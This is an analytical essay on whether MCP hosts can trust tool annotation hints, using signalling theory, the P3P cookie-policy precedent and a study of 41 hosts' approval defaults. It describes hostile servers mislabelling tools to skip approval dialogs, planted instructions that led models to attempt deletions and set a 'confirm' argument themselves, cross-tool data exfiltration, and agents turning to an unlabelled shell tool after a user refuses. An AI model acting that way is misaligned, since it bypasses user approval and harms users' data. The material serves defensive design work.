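Suppose a tool is either safe or harmful, and its author knows which but the host doesn't. The author either labels the tool read-only or leaves the hint out, and the host then either skips the dialog or shows it. As before, a dialog lowers the user's payoff by c and a harmful call lowers it by H. For simplicity, assume a dialog always stops the harm. When the host skips the dialog, the author of a safe tool gains s, because users like tools that interrupt them less. The author of a harmful tool gains g, such as the money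 the tool steals.

| | Host skips the dialog | Host asks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tool | Author gains s, user loses nothing | Author gains nothing, user loses c |
| Harmful tool | Author gains g, user loses H | Author gains nothing, user loses c |

Both types of author prefer that the host skip the dialog. If the host skipped more dialogs for tools labelled read-only, every author would add the label, and the host could no longer use it to tell safe tools from harmful ones. The host would then compare r × H with c, as it would without hints, where r is the share of all tools that are harmful.

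A hint can have a lot of safety weight and carry no information. If a host skips the dialog for labelled tools and shows it for the rest, the hint determines whether the user sees the dialog. But if every author supplies the label, the host never shows the dialog, even for a harmful tool.

The number of hostile authors can also change. Suppose it costs f to publish a hostile tool and each such tool gets one call. If the host always skipped the dialog, hostile authors would keep arriving as long as g was more than f, and if it always asked, they would leave. In the equilibrium between these extremes, the harmful share of labelled tools is exactly c / H, and the host skips a randomly chosen fraction f / g of the dialogs. With a 10-cent dialog, a $2,000 theft and a $50 publishing cost, one labelled tool in 20,000 is hostile and the host skips 2.5% of dialogs. Skipping and asking then cost the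 user the same on average, so the user is no better off than if the host asked about every call.

The label becomes informative if some authors of harmful tools want the dialog, because they then have no reason to lie. The author of an honest file-deletion tool, for example, would rather have the user check the path than lose a file. Suppose that out of 1,000 tools, 800 are safe and have the label, and 200 can do harm. Of those 200, 198 have authors who want the host to ask, so they leave the label off. The other two have hostile authors, who add it. Two of the 802 labeled tools are then harmful, or about 0.25%, compared with 20% of all tools.

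An informative hint may still not justify skipping the dialog. If the two hostile tools steal $2,000 each, skipping the dialog costs about $5 per labelled tool on average, so a host whose dialogs cost 10 cents should still show them. A hint is informative if most tool authors are well-meaning, but a host guarding against large losses can skip dialogs only if nearly all of them are.

A host that believes whatever it receives does worse. Kartik shows that credulous receivers can sometimes restrain a sender, because a sender who exaggerates to them may get a bigger response than it wanted. In the investment example, the client might buy far more than even the adviser wants. But if the conflict of interest is large enough, the sender's best message to a credulous receiver is the highest possible claim, whatever the truth. Hostile authors are in that position because they always want the dialog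 gone.

### What proof would change

The outcome is very different if senders can keep quiet but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or state a minimum, such as "at least three apples", but any statement must be true. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have earned more by saying so. For the same reason, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Sellers foresee this reasoning, so they reveal the true number.

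*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several facts about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose a lie or the law forbids lying. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman holds back, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant.

MCP's pessimistic default for tools without hints resembles this buyer's scepticism. If false hints were impossible, the default would work much as the buyer's scepticism does in Grossman's example. Developers would label their safe tools to avoid the dialogs, and most unlabelled tools would be ones that need a dialog.

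Assuming the worst about silent sellers works only if the worst sellers can't make a better claim. A seller with an empty box can't claim it holds six apples, but the developer of a file-deleting tool can set `readOnlyHint` to true. Grossman argues that buyers would treat sellers who make claims without a warranty as if they had said nothing. By that reasoning, a host should treat an unproven `readOnlyHint: true` from an untrusted server like a missing hint, and ask the user for approval. Where sellers can offer neither proof nor warranty, Grossman expects the "lemons" problem, in which good and bad products sell at the same price because buyers can't tell them apart. For tools, the equivalent would be hosts showing the same approval dialogs for safe and dangerous tools.

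The default also makes lying more attractive. An author's gain from a false label is the difference in how the host treats labelled and unlabelled tools, which is greatest when the host restricts tools with missing hints and trusts the hints it receives.

A missing hint in MCP is less informative than silence in these models, which assume that sellers know their own quality and can reveal it for free. Milgrom even assumes that the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding information. Many tool authors have probably never thought about hints, so a missing hint often reflects inattention. Asking is still the careful response, but the host learns little about the tool from a missing hint.

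Milgrom also studies a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer no longer gets full disclosure. The comparison with MCP is loose, because the protocol fixes the four subjects that hints cover and server authors can't choose their own. But even provably true hints would omit facts such as the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp.

Grossman's other case suggests a partial substitute for proof. A carmaker that cannot prove a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, and this promise costs more if the car is bad. A publisher could likewise promise to compensate users if a tool labelled read-only deletes a file. The promise would be cheap for an honest publisher with reliable tools and expensive for a hostile one. But it would have value only if users could find the publisher, show that the tool caused the loss, and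 collect the money.

### When lying has a price

Kartik models claims that fall between cheap talk and proof by giving the sender a cost that rises with the size of the lie. The cost can be a penalty after a random check such as a tax audit, the work of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. With no cost, the model reduces to cheap talk, and as the cost grows without limit, senders come close to telling the truth. In the version with a fixed bias b, the receiver learns something when b is below 0.25 + k, where k is the intensity of the lying cost, rather than only when b is below 0.25.

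Between these extremes, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts what they say. The receiver would discount a truthful sender's claim too, so exaggeration persists even though it harms the sender and fools nobody on average. Senders at the top of the scale can't stand out because they have no higher claim to make. `readOnlyHint` has this problem in an extreme form, because a thief can set it to true just as the author of an exceptionally safe tool can.

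For the game with two types of tool, the condition for honesty is simple. Suppose a false label gains a hostile author g, someone detects the lie with probability d, and the author then pays a penalty F. Lying is worth g − d × F on average and honesty is worth nothing, so honesty pays when

d × F > g.

To deter a lie, the chance of detection times the penalty has to exceed the gain from lying. This rule follows from having only two types and isn't Kartik's own result. In Kartik's model, quality varies continuously, so very small lies are possible and carry very small penalties, and some exaggeration survives any finite penalty. With two types, the only possible lie is a large one, which a large enough expected penalty can eliminate.

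The same condition, F > g/d, holds if a tool keeps stealing until someone notices. If each call exposes the lie with probability d, the tool gets 1/d calls on average and its author earns g/d, which the penalty F must exceed. If dialogs stop only a fraction q of harmful calls, the author gains only q × g by lying, because the rest would have succeeded anyway. This fits postmark-mcp, whose author had almost nothing to gain from a false hint.

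To deter a $2,000 theft with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $20,000. Even if detection were certain, it would have to exceed $2,000. If the worst penalty is removal from a registry, an author who can start again under a new name for $50 loses about $50. Better detection would end the theft sooner but wouldn't deter that author. A signature can help identify who is to blame, but it adds to the penalty only if someone can then make that person pay.

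An established company has more to lose by mislabelling its tools. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect future profits. By analogy, a company that sells a paid service through its MCP server has a reason to label its tools truthfully even if nobody fines it. That reason disappears if an attacker takes over the server, as happened at Postman, because the attacker doesn't lose the company's future business.

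Farrell and Rabin interpret the evidence on cheap talk as suggesting that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie. This is a reason to expect more accurate hints from ordinary tool authors, even without a penalty for lying, but people who set out to steal are unlikely to be so honest.

Penalties would also affect careless authors. If an author's labels are wrong with probability e, each label carries an expected penalty of e × d × F, where d is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. With a 1% error rate, a 10% chance of detection and a $25,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $25 per label, which may exceed s, the author's benefit from fewer dialogs. Since MCP hints are optional, heavy penalties would probably lead authors to provide fewer but more reliable hints.

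### P3P, a historical test

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a 2002 web standard for describing a site's privacy practices in machine-readable form. A site could send a compact policy, a short string of coded tokens, with each cookie. For example, `TEL` meant the site might use the data for telephone marketing. Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 used these policies to decide which cookies to block.

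By default, the browser rejected third-party cookies, those set by a site other than the one the user was visiting, if they came without a compact policy. It also rejected them if the policy declared that the site collected identifying data without giving users a choice. A site that declared nothing therefore got the worst treatment, as under MCP's pessimistic default, while any site could easily make a favourable declaration, whether or not it was true.

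Leon, Cranor and colleagues studied what websites did in response in *Token Attempt* (2010). Lorrie Cranor had earlier helped steer the P3P specification (IAPP, *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, 2010). In August 2010 the researchers visited 55,636 web addresses, most from a search engine's stored records, and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. They couldn't see what the sites did with people's data, so they used a program to look for errors within the policies themselves.

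Leon and colleagues found at least one error in 11,176 policies, or 33.7%. Of these, 6,402 lacked required tokens and 3,839 contained tokens that don't exist. The most common contradiction, in 3,977, was declaring that the site analysed individuals without declaring any data that could identify them. Some policies had several kinds of error. A few domains with many sites repeated the same faults, and when the researchers grouped identical policies by domain, the share with errors fell to 23.7%.

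Internet Explorer's default filter would have accepted 99% of all policies and 98% of the faulty ones. It checked only for unfavourable combinations of tokens and ignored unrecognised tokens. Amazon's policy consisted of a single made-up token, `AMZN`, and Facebook's 2009 policy consisted of `HONK`.

The patterns of errors that Leon and colleagues found suggest different causes, so an error in a policy isn't necessarily a lie. A policy can also be false without containing any errors.

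| Pattern | Policies | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| A superfluous letter on one token, with no other fault (not counted as an error) | 5,295 | Honest mistake |
| Decisions about individuals declared without identifying data | 1,059 | Mostly misunderstanding, since 40% of these sites also published the full policy that P3P required |
| `CAO PSA OUR`, an invalid policy from a Microsoft support page | 2,756 | Copied to stop the browser blocking cookies |
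| A policy from an O'Reilly blog post on getting past the filter (counted as error-free) | 4,360 | Copied to stop the browser blocking cookies |

The 7,116 sites that used the two copied texts account for 21% of all the policies collected. Only 43 of them also had a full policy, compared with 21% of the whole sample. The O'Reilly text passed every automatic check, so Leon and colleagues examined 30 of the sites that used it. Fifteen had no human-readable privacy policy, and none of the other fifteen had one that properly matched the tokens. The error count therefore includes many harmless mistakes but misses thousands of policies that sites probably never compared with their own practices.

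Many people who copied these texts probably just wanted to fix a broken website. Microsoft suggested its text for sites that split a page into frames, where the browser could mistake a site's own content for a third party's. These people fall between careless and hostile authors. They may have meant no harm, but they wrote whatever the browser's filter would accept, so their declarations, unlike typing errors, depended on the filter's rule. A host that starts to reward a hint could therefore make it less accurate even if no attacker exploits it.

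The results fit the theory fairly well. Sites that wanted to set cookies all wanted the browser to accept them, and almost all sent a policy that it would accept, so the browser could learn very little from the policies. The expected penalty was also close to zero. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had taken no action over a deceptive one. A privacy seal made no visible difference, as 34% of compact policies from sites certified by the company TRUSTe had errors, about the same as in the whole sample.

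The study doesn't prove the theory. Some of the 99% may have deserved to pass, and Leon and colleagues had no way to measure how many. They also had no comparison group of sites facing a browser without the rule. The best evidence that the rule caused the false declarations is the advice that people copied, since its stated purpose was to get cookies past the filter. The theory has trouble explaining network advertisers, which depend on third-party cookies and should have had the strongest reason to misstate their practices. Only 11 of the 75 in the sample sent a compact policy with their opt-out cookie, and just one of those policies had a detectable error. But 11 is a small number, and a policy with no detectable error can still be false.

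Leon and colleagues expected errors to become rarer if the browser rejected faulty policies, though sites might then make more errors that software can't easily detect. The same would probably be true of a host that rejected contradictory hints. It would catch a tool marked both read-only and destructive, but a hostile author would send consistent hints.

For now, developers have less incentive to mislabel tools in MCP than sites had to misstate their policies in P3P. Internet Explorer applied one public rule to a very large number of users, and a blocked cookie could break a site. Few MCP hosts act on hints, and a dialog is only a nuisance. If popular hosts began to skip dialogs for `readOnlyHint: true`, developers would probably soon find advice online to use that setting just to avoid the dialogs, as happened with P3P. A sudden rise in tools labelled read-only would then be a reason to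 trust the label less.

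## What are hints good for when the server is honest?

An honest server will carry out a bad instruction because it usually can't distinguish a call the model got wrong from one the user wanted. The best case for hints is that the host can use them to decide which calls need a confirmation dialog, as with the company's file server described earlier. Hints used this way don't have to restrain the server, so it matters much less who wrote them.

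### A request to clean up files

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up the old files in a project folder. The model lists the folder, reads 12 files, and proposes deleting three. Two are abandoned drafts. The third is `lease-2021.pdf`, which is old but still in force.

If the server's hints are accurate, a host that follows them runs the 13 reading calls without asking and shows three dialogs, each with the path of one file. The user refuses to delete the lease, which a host that never asks would have deleted. If the host asks about every call, it shows 16 dialogs, and the user may be approving them without reading by the time the lease comes up. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this alert fatigue. It adds that permission prompts assume the user understands what a call will do, which is easier with a file path than with a shell command.

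The same three dialogs would appear if one of the 12 files contained a planted instruction to delete the lease. When Yao and colleagues asked agents to delete a note, two hosts, Crush and Codex CLI, showed a dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the call.

Accurate hints can also help after the user approves a call. If the connection drops before the server confirms a deletion, `idempotentHint: true` means the host can resend the call without asking the user again. For a payment tool without that hint, the host should first check whether the payment went through.

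### Could the server ask instead?

An honest developer could build the check into the tool. For example, the tool could take a `confirm` argument and do nothing until it is true, but the model fills in that argument. Yao and colleagues tested such a server with planted instructions that didn't mention `confirm`. The models attempted the unwanted deletion 169 times and set `confirm` to true themselves in 127 of those attempts. One model never followed the planted instructions, but when the user had requested a deletion, it set `confirm` to true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server asked for it. The argument therefore gives the server no evidence that a person agreed.

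MCP also has a mechanism called elicitation, in which the server sends a question for the host to show the user. This involves a person only if the host can display the question. Among 1,000 server repositories, Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that ask this way by default, and 130 of them can still run without a human answer when the host can't relay the question. If such tools always refused instead, some would block calls the user had just approved in the host's own dialog, because the server can't detect that approval.

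The host is therefore a better place than the server for a confirmation prompt, provided that it has one. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect hosts to check destructive calls. However, most hosts in the study had no approval step by default.

### Four uses, and the trust each one needs

In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers named four uses for hints. The most common is confirmation prompts. The others are graduated trust (weighing a hint by what the host knows about the server), a better interface, and policy engines.

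At the time, no MCP client let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in approval dialogs. The closest equivalent in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

The maintainers' test is whether a label needs trust to be useful, and the answer depends on how the label is used. A wrong hint in a menu filter does the user little harm as long as the host still requires confirmation before dangerous calls. Using a hint in a policy engine requires some trust, but less if the engine checks the hint against other information. For example, it could ignore a read-only hint if the tool's account has write permission. Skipping a confirmation dialog based on the hint alone requires the most trust, and even an honest author may have labelled the tool carelessly.

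The maintainers distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces a limit. This distinction is also easier to apply when the server is honest. In the clean-up example, a hint is good enough for choosing when to interrupt the user. If losing the lease would be a disaster, the user needs a backup or a file permission that blocks deletion, because those still work when the label is wrong or the user clicks the wrong button. The maintainers advise host developers to use hints for the interface and deterministic controls for safety guarantees.

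All of this depends on someone being there to answer confirmation prompts. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused the deletion because nobody could approve it, which was safe but left the job undone. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while businesses want more kinds of annotation than MCP has.

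### What could justify calling a server trusted?

The maintainers admit that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. But installation shows only that the user once wanted what the server offers. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use.

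Clients can draw finer distinctions between servers. One client, whose source code is on docs.rs, sorts them into trusted, untrusted and sandboxed. It offers every tool from a trusted server and relaxes some checks. From a sandboxed server it offers only the tools on an approved list, and none if the list is empty. Such a scheme still needs grounds for classifying each server. Three grounds are plausible, and they differ in what they support and how they end.

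| Ground for trust | What it covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The same organisation runs the host and the server | The author's motives, and the power to inspect the code and correct a label | A takeover of the server or its build system, or a transfer to an outside supplier |
| A contract binds the operator | Whatever the terms promise | Expiry, new terms, or an operator who can't or won't pay |
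| Someone reviewed the code and pinned the version | The match between the hints and that version | Any update, including one to a dependency |

An organisation that controls both the host and the server has less need of standard hints. The maintainers suggest that it can put private labels in `_meta`, a field for custom information about a tool. But an off-the-shelf host won't recognise private labels, so a company that buys its host can still benefit from standard hints.

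Trusting a server's operator also doesn't make everything the server returns trustworthy, since an honest mail or calendar server can still deliver instructions planted by a stranger. The NSA recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has passed a security review. A client may therefore have good reason to trust a server's hints but not the content it returns.

Contracts are most useful where the user already depends on the operator. OpenAI advises developers to choose servers hosted by the service providers themselves, such as Stripe's own payment server, over third-party versions. A business that already processes payments through Stripe then doesn't have to trust anyone new. But OpenAI also warns that servers may change their tools' behaviour unexpectedly. Ordinary terms of service probably don't cover hints, so a contract would support them only if it required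 accurate labels and notice of changes, and even then compensation wouldn't restore a deleted file.

Code review gives the most direct evidence, because the reviewer can compare each hint with what the tool does. Stacklok (2026), a company that curates a collection of MCP servers, proposes checking the source code of any tool marked read-only to confirm that it doesn't write to anything outside itself. The customer of a remote server often has no code to review, and usually can't tell whether the operator is still running a version that someone else reviewed. Pinning a local server to a reviewed version avoids that problem but delays security fixes, so the NSA recommends an inventory of deployed servers with their versions, patch history and known flaws.

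NSA also finds that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities without anyone's approval. A host could partly guard against this by saving the tool list at review and returning to the pessimistic defaults for any tool whose definition changes, but it wouldn't notice new code behind an unchanged definition. Trust can also be limited to particular tools. OpenAI's API requires approval for every MCP call by default, but developers can waive it for just the tools they name.

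### One label for a tool that does many things

Even an honest author can't give an accurate fixed label to a tool whose effect depends on its arguments. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, that runs whatever database query the model supplies, so the right hints depend on the query.

| Query | Accurate `readOnlyHint` | Accurate `destructiveHint` |
|---|---|---|
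| `SELECT`, which retrieves records | true | No meaning |
| `INSERT`, which adds records | false | false |
| `DROP`, which deletes a whole table | false | true |

The tool's author has to choose one set of hint values for all queries, and the careful choice is to mark the tool as destructive because some queries could be. If 95 out of 100 queries only retrieve records, a host that asks for confirmation before every call to a destructive tool will show 95 needless dialogs. Marking the tool read-only would remove those dialogs, but also the five for queries that do more than retrieve records.

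The author could instead offer two tools, one for reading and one for everything else. The server would then have to prevent the reading tool from writing, preferably by giving it a database account without write permission. Checking that the query begins with `SELECT` isn't enough, because in some databases a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data.

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), by Sam Morrow of GitHub, proposes a more general solution for MCP. Before calling a tool, the host could send the server a `tools/resolve` request with the intended arguments, and the server would return hints for that call. A `manage_files` tool that is destructive in general could then count as read-only when the requested action is "read". Hosts that don't send the request would still use the fixed hints, which describe the worst case. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April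 2026, lists the proposal as a draft and leaves open whether hints should vary between calls at all.

The proposal would reduce needless dialogs on honest servers, but a `tools/resolve` request would send the server the arguments before the user had approved the call, so the host would have to trust the server with any private data in them. The MCP specification recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, partly to prevent leaks.

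More precise hints also wouldn't remove the need to look at each call's arguments. Deleting a draft and deleting a lease are both destructive, and only the path tells them apart. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes files. Writing to a test file in the user's workspace is fine, but writing to `.bashrc`, which contains commands that run when the user opens a terminal, probably isn't.

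Sometimes the danger in a tool call is in a single argument. An agent that summarises a web page in an email has to put text from the page into the message, but it shouldn't take the recipient from the page. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) argues that a rule for the whole call must either block this useful task or allow the attack. It proposes tracking where each argument came from and checking whether that source may influence an argument with that role. A tool's hints can't make this distinction, because the tool's author doesn't know where the model will get its arguments.

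### Safe tools that are dangerous together

An honest server's developer also doesn't know which other tools the user has connected. OpenAI describes a web page with instructions to look up a customer in a company's private database and put the customer's email address in a URL. Fetching that URL would send the address to whoever runs the site. The database tool only reads, and the web tool's developer could reasonably mark that tool read-only too. A host that skips confirmation dialogs for read-only tools would show none during the theft, even though every hint was accurate.

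The harm can happen without an attacker. In one case that Adam and colleagues observed, a user asked an agent running Claude 4.5 Haiku to create a new project with a configuration file copied from an old project, and then to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contained a private access key, so the agent published the key too. Both operations were ordinary, and the user had requested both.

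Hints can help somewhat with combinations of tools. In the customer example, `openWorldHint: true` on the web tool would let a host block that tool once the session had accessed private data. But none of the four hints marks a tool as a source of private data, so the host would have to get that information elsewhere. Employees of GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say the proposal grew out of gaps the two companies found when running the protocol in production.

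OpenAI recommends separating the tools for tasks that combine public and private information. A developer can collect the public facts in one request that has only web search, then pass the relevant ones to a second request that has only the customer database. The second request may still contain planted instructions from the web, but the model has no web tool to send customer records out.

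## Can a host believe hints that add caution and ignore those that waive it?

A host that knows nothing about a server's author has no reason to believe `readOnlyHint: true`, but it can act on `destructiveHint: true` from the same server at little risk. If the warning is false, the user sees one needless dialog, but if the host ignores a true warning, the user may lose a file. A host could therefore let hints increase its caution but never reduce it.

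### The one-way rule

Suppose a host has three levels of care for a tool call: 0 means run it, 1 means ask the user first, and 2 means block it. Let h be the level the host would choose if it ignored the server's hints, and let s be the level the hints call for. Under the one-way rule, the host applies

required care = max(h, s).

The host requires the larger of h, the level of care it would have applied anyway, and the level the server's hint indicates. A hostile author therefore can't lower the required care below h, whatever the server sends.

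| Tool and hint | h | s | Required care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files, falsely marked read-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | The user is still asked, so the lie fails |
| Deletes files, truthfully marked destructive | 0 | 1 | 1 | The user sees a dialog that the host would have skipped |
| Lists files, truthfully marked read-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | The user sees a needless dialog |
| Lists files, falsely marked destructive | 0 | 1 | 1 | The user sees a needless dialog |
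| Deletes files, falsely marked read-only | 0 | 0 | 0 | The files are gone |

The last row shows that the rule only preserves whatever protection the host already had. If the host had none, a hostile author can do harm without lying about the tool.

When a server sends several hints, s is the highest level that any of them calls for. Some precautions can't be ranked on a single scale. For example, scanning a tool's output for planted instructions is neither more nor less careful than asking the user before the tool runs. The host can apply the rule to each such precaution separately.

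The guarantee holds only if the server can't influence h, so the host has to set h from something the server doesn't control, such as the host's default or an administrator's setting. If the host guessed h from a tool's name, the tool's author could lower h by calling a deletion tool `list_files`, which is close to what went wrong in OpenClaw.

A warning is also more believable than a waiver. A hostile author doesn't want a confirmation dialog before the harmful call, so a warning on a dangerous tool most likely comes from someone who wants the user to check. The rule also doesn't give a server much new power over its own tools, because a server that can delay its tool with a needless dialog could already make the tool return an error.

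That argument fails for a hint that affects other servers' tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers discuss a possible `seesUntrustedData` hint. Once a tool marked with it had run, the host could tighten approvals for the rest of the session. A hostile server could use the hint to trigger approval dialogs throughout the session. No call would get less protection, but the user might well switch the feature off.

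### A warning that repeats what silence already implies

If a host strictly follows the protocol's pessimistic defaults, the one-way rule leaves the hints with no safety weight. Such a host treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so h is 1 for every unknown tool. A destructive hint also calls for level 1 and changes nothing, and the rule discards a read-only hint because it calls for level 0. The host therefore asks about every call.

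A more lenient host, with h at 0, benefits somewhat from warnings, but it also runs, without asking, every tool whose author left out the hints. The rule therefore either has no effect or leaves those tools unchecked, depending on the host's default. A host that doesn't want to ask about everything has to accept some waivers or learn about the tools in another way.

The hints' designers seem to have intended them to waive caution. The Model Context Protocol maintainers advise server authors to set `readOnlyHint: true` on tools that only read, `destructiveHint: false` on tools that only add, and `openWorldHint: false` on tools that work in a closed domain. All three values waive caution, so a host that uses the one-way rule would ignore them.

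How much this matters depends on how many hosts really do start from the pessimistic defaults.

### What 41 hosts do with a destructive hint

Very few do, according to Yao and colleagues, who read the source code of both servers and hosts.

The researchers chose servers from 29,242 GitHub repositories listed in the official MCP registry. Of these, 17,554 were public, neither archived nor copies of other projects, and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From that group, the researchers took the 200 with the most stars and another 800 at random. An automatic filter found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, mostly from signs such as "delete" in a tool's name.

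The researchers set aside 100 tools they had used to develop the filter and drew 366 of the rest for closer study. Two language models from different companies classified each tool separately, and a third settled their disagreements. A tool counted as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The two models agreed on this for 89% of the tools, and 269 were ultimately classified as destructive.

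Two people then classified 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on how the tool handles confirmation in 58 cases, and on whether it is destructive in 51 of the 56 cases they felt sure about. The other five were actions, such as renaming a project, that the models called destructive but the people considered reversible or harmless. The study therefore probably overcounts destructive tools, by about 12% according to the researchers' own estimate.

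The filter is a bigger weakness. When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found 319 destructive ones, 265 of which the filter had missed. After adjusting for the missed tools, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step in the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). That includes the 70% that also lack a destructive hint and another 20% that have only the hint, though the interval for the 20% is very wide (6.1% to 44%).

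The 41 hosts are 25 finished applications and 16 developer kits. An AI coding agent traced what each host does by default with an ordinary tool call. A second agent, from another company, independently traced 20 of them, and its results matched the first agent's for all 20.

| What the host does by default | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Asks the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decides from the hints (Codex CLI) | 1 |
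| Lets a language model decide (Qwen Code) | 1 |
| Has no approval step | 32 |

A destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts, all except Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Seven of the 39 would have asked for confirmation anyway, and the other 32 ignored the hint. VS Code, one of the seven, skips its dialog for tools marked read-only, so it reverses the one-way rule by acting on hints that waive caution but not on hints that add it.

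The sample favours popular open-source projects. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the share of application pairs without enforced approval from 60.7% to 47.5%. Yao and colleagues classified these seven from the applications' documentation.

### Where a warning would change something

On the 32 hosts without an approval step, h is 0, so a truthful warning could do some good if the host acted on it. In the study, about 35% of the destructive tools that the filter flagged rely on a destructive hint alone, and 16 of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step. If those 16 began to ask for approval of tools marked destructive, the unapproved share would fall by roughly 35% of 64%, or about 22 percentage points.

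| Rule in all 25 applications | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Non-destructive pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Present defaults, plus a dialog for tools marked destructive | About 38% (estimate) | Unknown |
| Ask unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Ask about every call | 0% | 100% |

The real drop could be somewhat larger, because some tools with a weak confirmation step of their own may also carry the hint. But the estimate is too favourable in one respect, because authors seem less likely to label the tools that the filter missed. With those tools included, the unapproved share across all 41 hosts is 77.3%, and heeding warnings would reduce it only to about 62%.

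Acting on warnings is an easy improvement for a lenient host, but it helps much less than changing the default, because most destructive tools carry no warning.

A lenient host can also let a refused action through when the agent switches to an unlabelled tool. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make permission decisions, participants described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user refuses a request. If a user refuses a call to a labelled `delete_file`, the agent may turn to an unlabelled tool that runs shell commands, and a lenient host would run it without asking.

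Warnings are also useful when the host's label is too lenient. Suppose an administrator has exempted `archive_project` from dialogs because it only copied files. A later version also deletes the originals, and its honest author sets `destructiveHint` to true. Under the one-way rule, the user sees a dialog because the server's hint s is 1, even though the host's label h is 0.

A remembered approval can go out of date in the same way. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the "Allow and remember" option that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, gained in February 2026. For the rest of the session, Codex skips the approval dialog for calls with the same server, connector and tool name. It doesn't compare the tool's hints, so if nothing else intervenes, the approval would still apply after the server added a warning. A host could instead cancel a remembered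 approval whenever the tool's hints become more cautious than they were when the user gave it. A user who knowingly approved a destructive tool would then not be asked repeatedly.

Finally, a warning can have more effect than a missing hint if the host can do something stronger than ask the user. Vaughan describes a Codex setting, `destructive_enabled = false`, that makes an app's tools unavailable if they are marked destructive. With that setting, a warning calls for level 2. An unlabelled tool would stay at level 1 if the setting applies only to hints the server sends, as Vaughan's description suggests. A company could use the setting to keep an agent away from correctly labelled deletion tools on its own server, but it wouldn't stop a hostile author, who would leave the hint out.

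### How Codex CLI resolves conflicting hints

Codex CLI follows the one-way rule in part. OpenAI's current documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, states that Codex always requires approval for a call to a tool that advertises a destructive annotation, even if the tool also advertises a read-only hint. This is stricter than the protocol's schema, which would let a host ignore the destructive hint in that case.

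It used to do the opposite. Before 20 February 2026, its approval function asked the user only if `readOnlyHint` was explicitly false and either `destructiveHint` or `openWorldHint` was true. A tool marked both read-only and destructive therefore ran without a dialog, and one of the project's tests checked for this behavior. *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) made the function check `destructiveHint` first and reversed the test.

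That function still showed no dialog for a tool with no hints, because it checked for an explicit false and didn't treat a missing hint as one. Yao and colleagues later read a version that does show the dialog in that case. It skips the dialog only if a tool is marked read-only and isn't marked destructive, or if it is marked both non-destructive and closed-world.

When a host checks for conflicting hints, it should count only values that the server actually sent. Suppose a server marks a tool read-only and omits `destructiveHint`, which has no meaning for such a tool. If the host fills in the default value, true, and then lets the destructive hint win, it will ask the user about a tool that the server never marked as destructive.

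Tool authors often set `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` together. Trofimov and Novikov found that 52.8% of the tools in their census are marked read-only and also have a value for `destructiveHint`, or 26.0% excluding the largest publisher. One wrong value on any of these tools would produce a contradiction.

*The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) explains `writes`, an optional approval mode that Codex gained in July 2026. The mode skips the approval dialog for tools marked read-only, unless they are also marked destructive, and shows it for all other tools. It doesn't offer to remember approvals, so every call that might write gets its own dialog.

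| Hints the server sends | Codex default | `writes` mode | One-way rule with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Read-only and destructive | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Non-destructive and closed-world | Run | Ask | Ask |
| Read-only and non-destructive | Run | Run | Ask |

A hostile author would avoid the contradiction by sending the pair in the last row, and both Codex modes would then run the tool without prompting the user.

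### What the 5.4% measures

If every host asks for approval unless a tool is marked safe, 5.4% of pairs still go unapproved, and all of them involve a destructive tool that was marked safe. Yao and colleagues assume honest servers, so this figure measures mistakes and differences over what "destructive" means, not how well the rule would hold up against lies. A hostile author can avoid the approval request by setting one value, so the unapproved share for hostile authors could be close to 100%.

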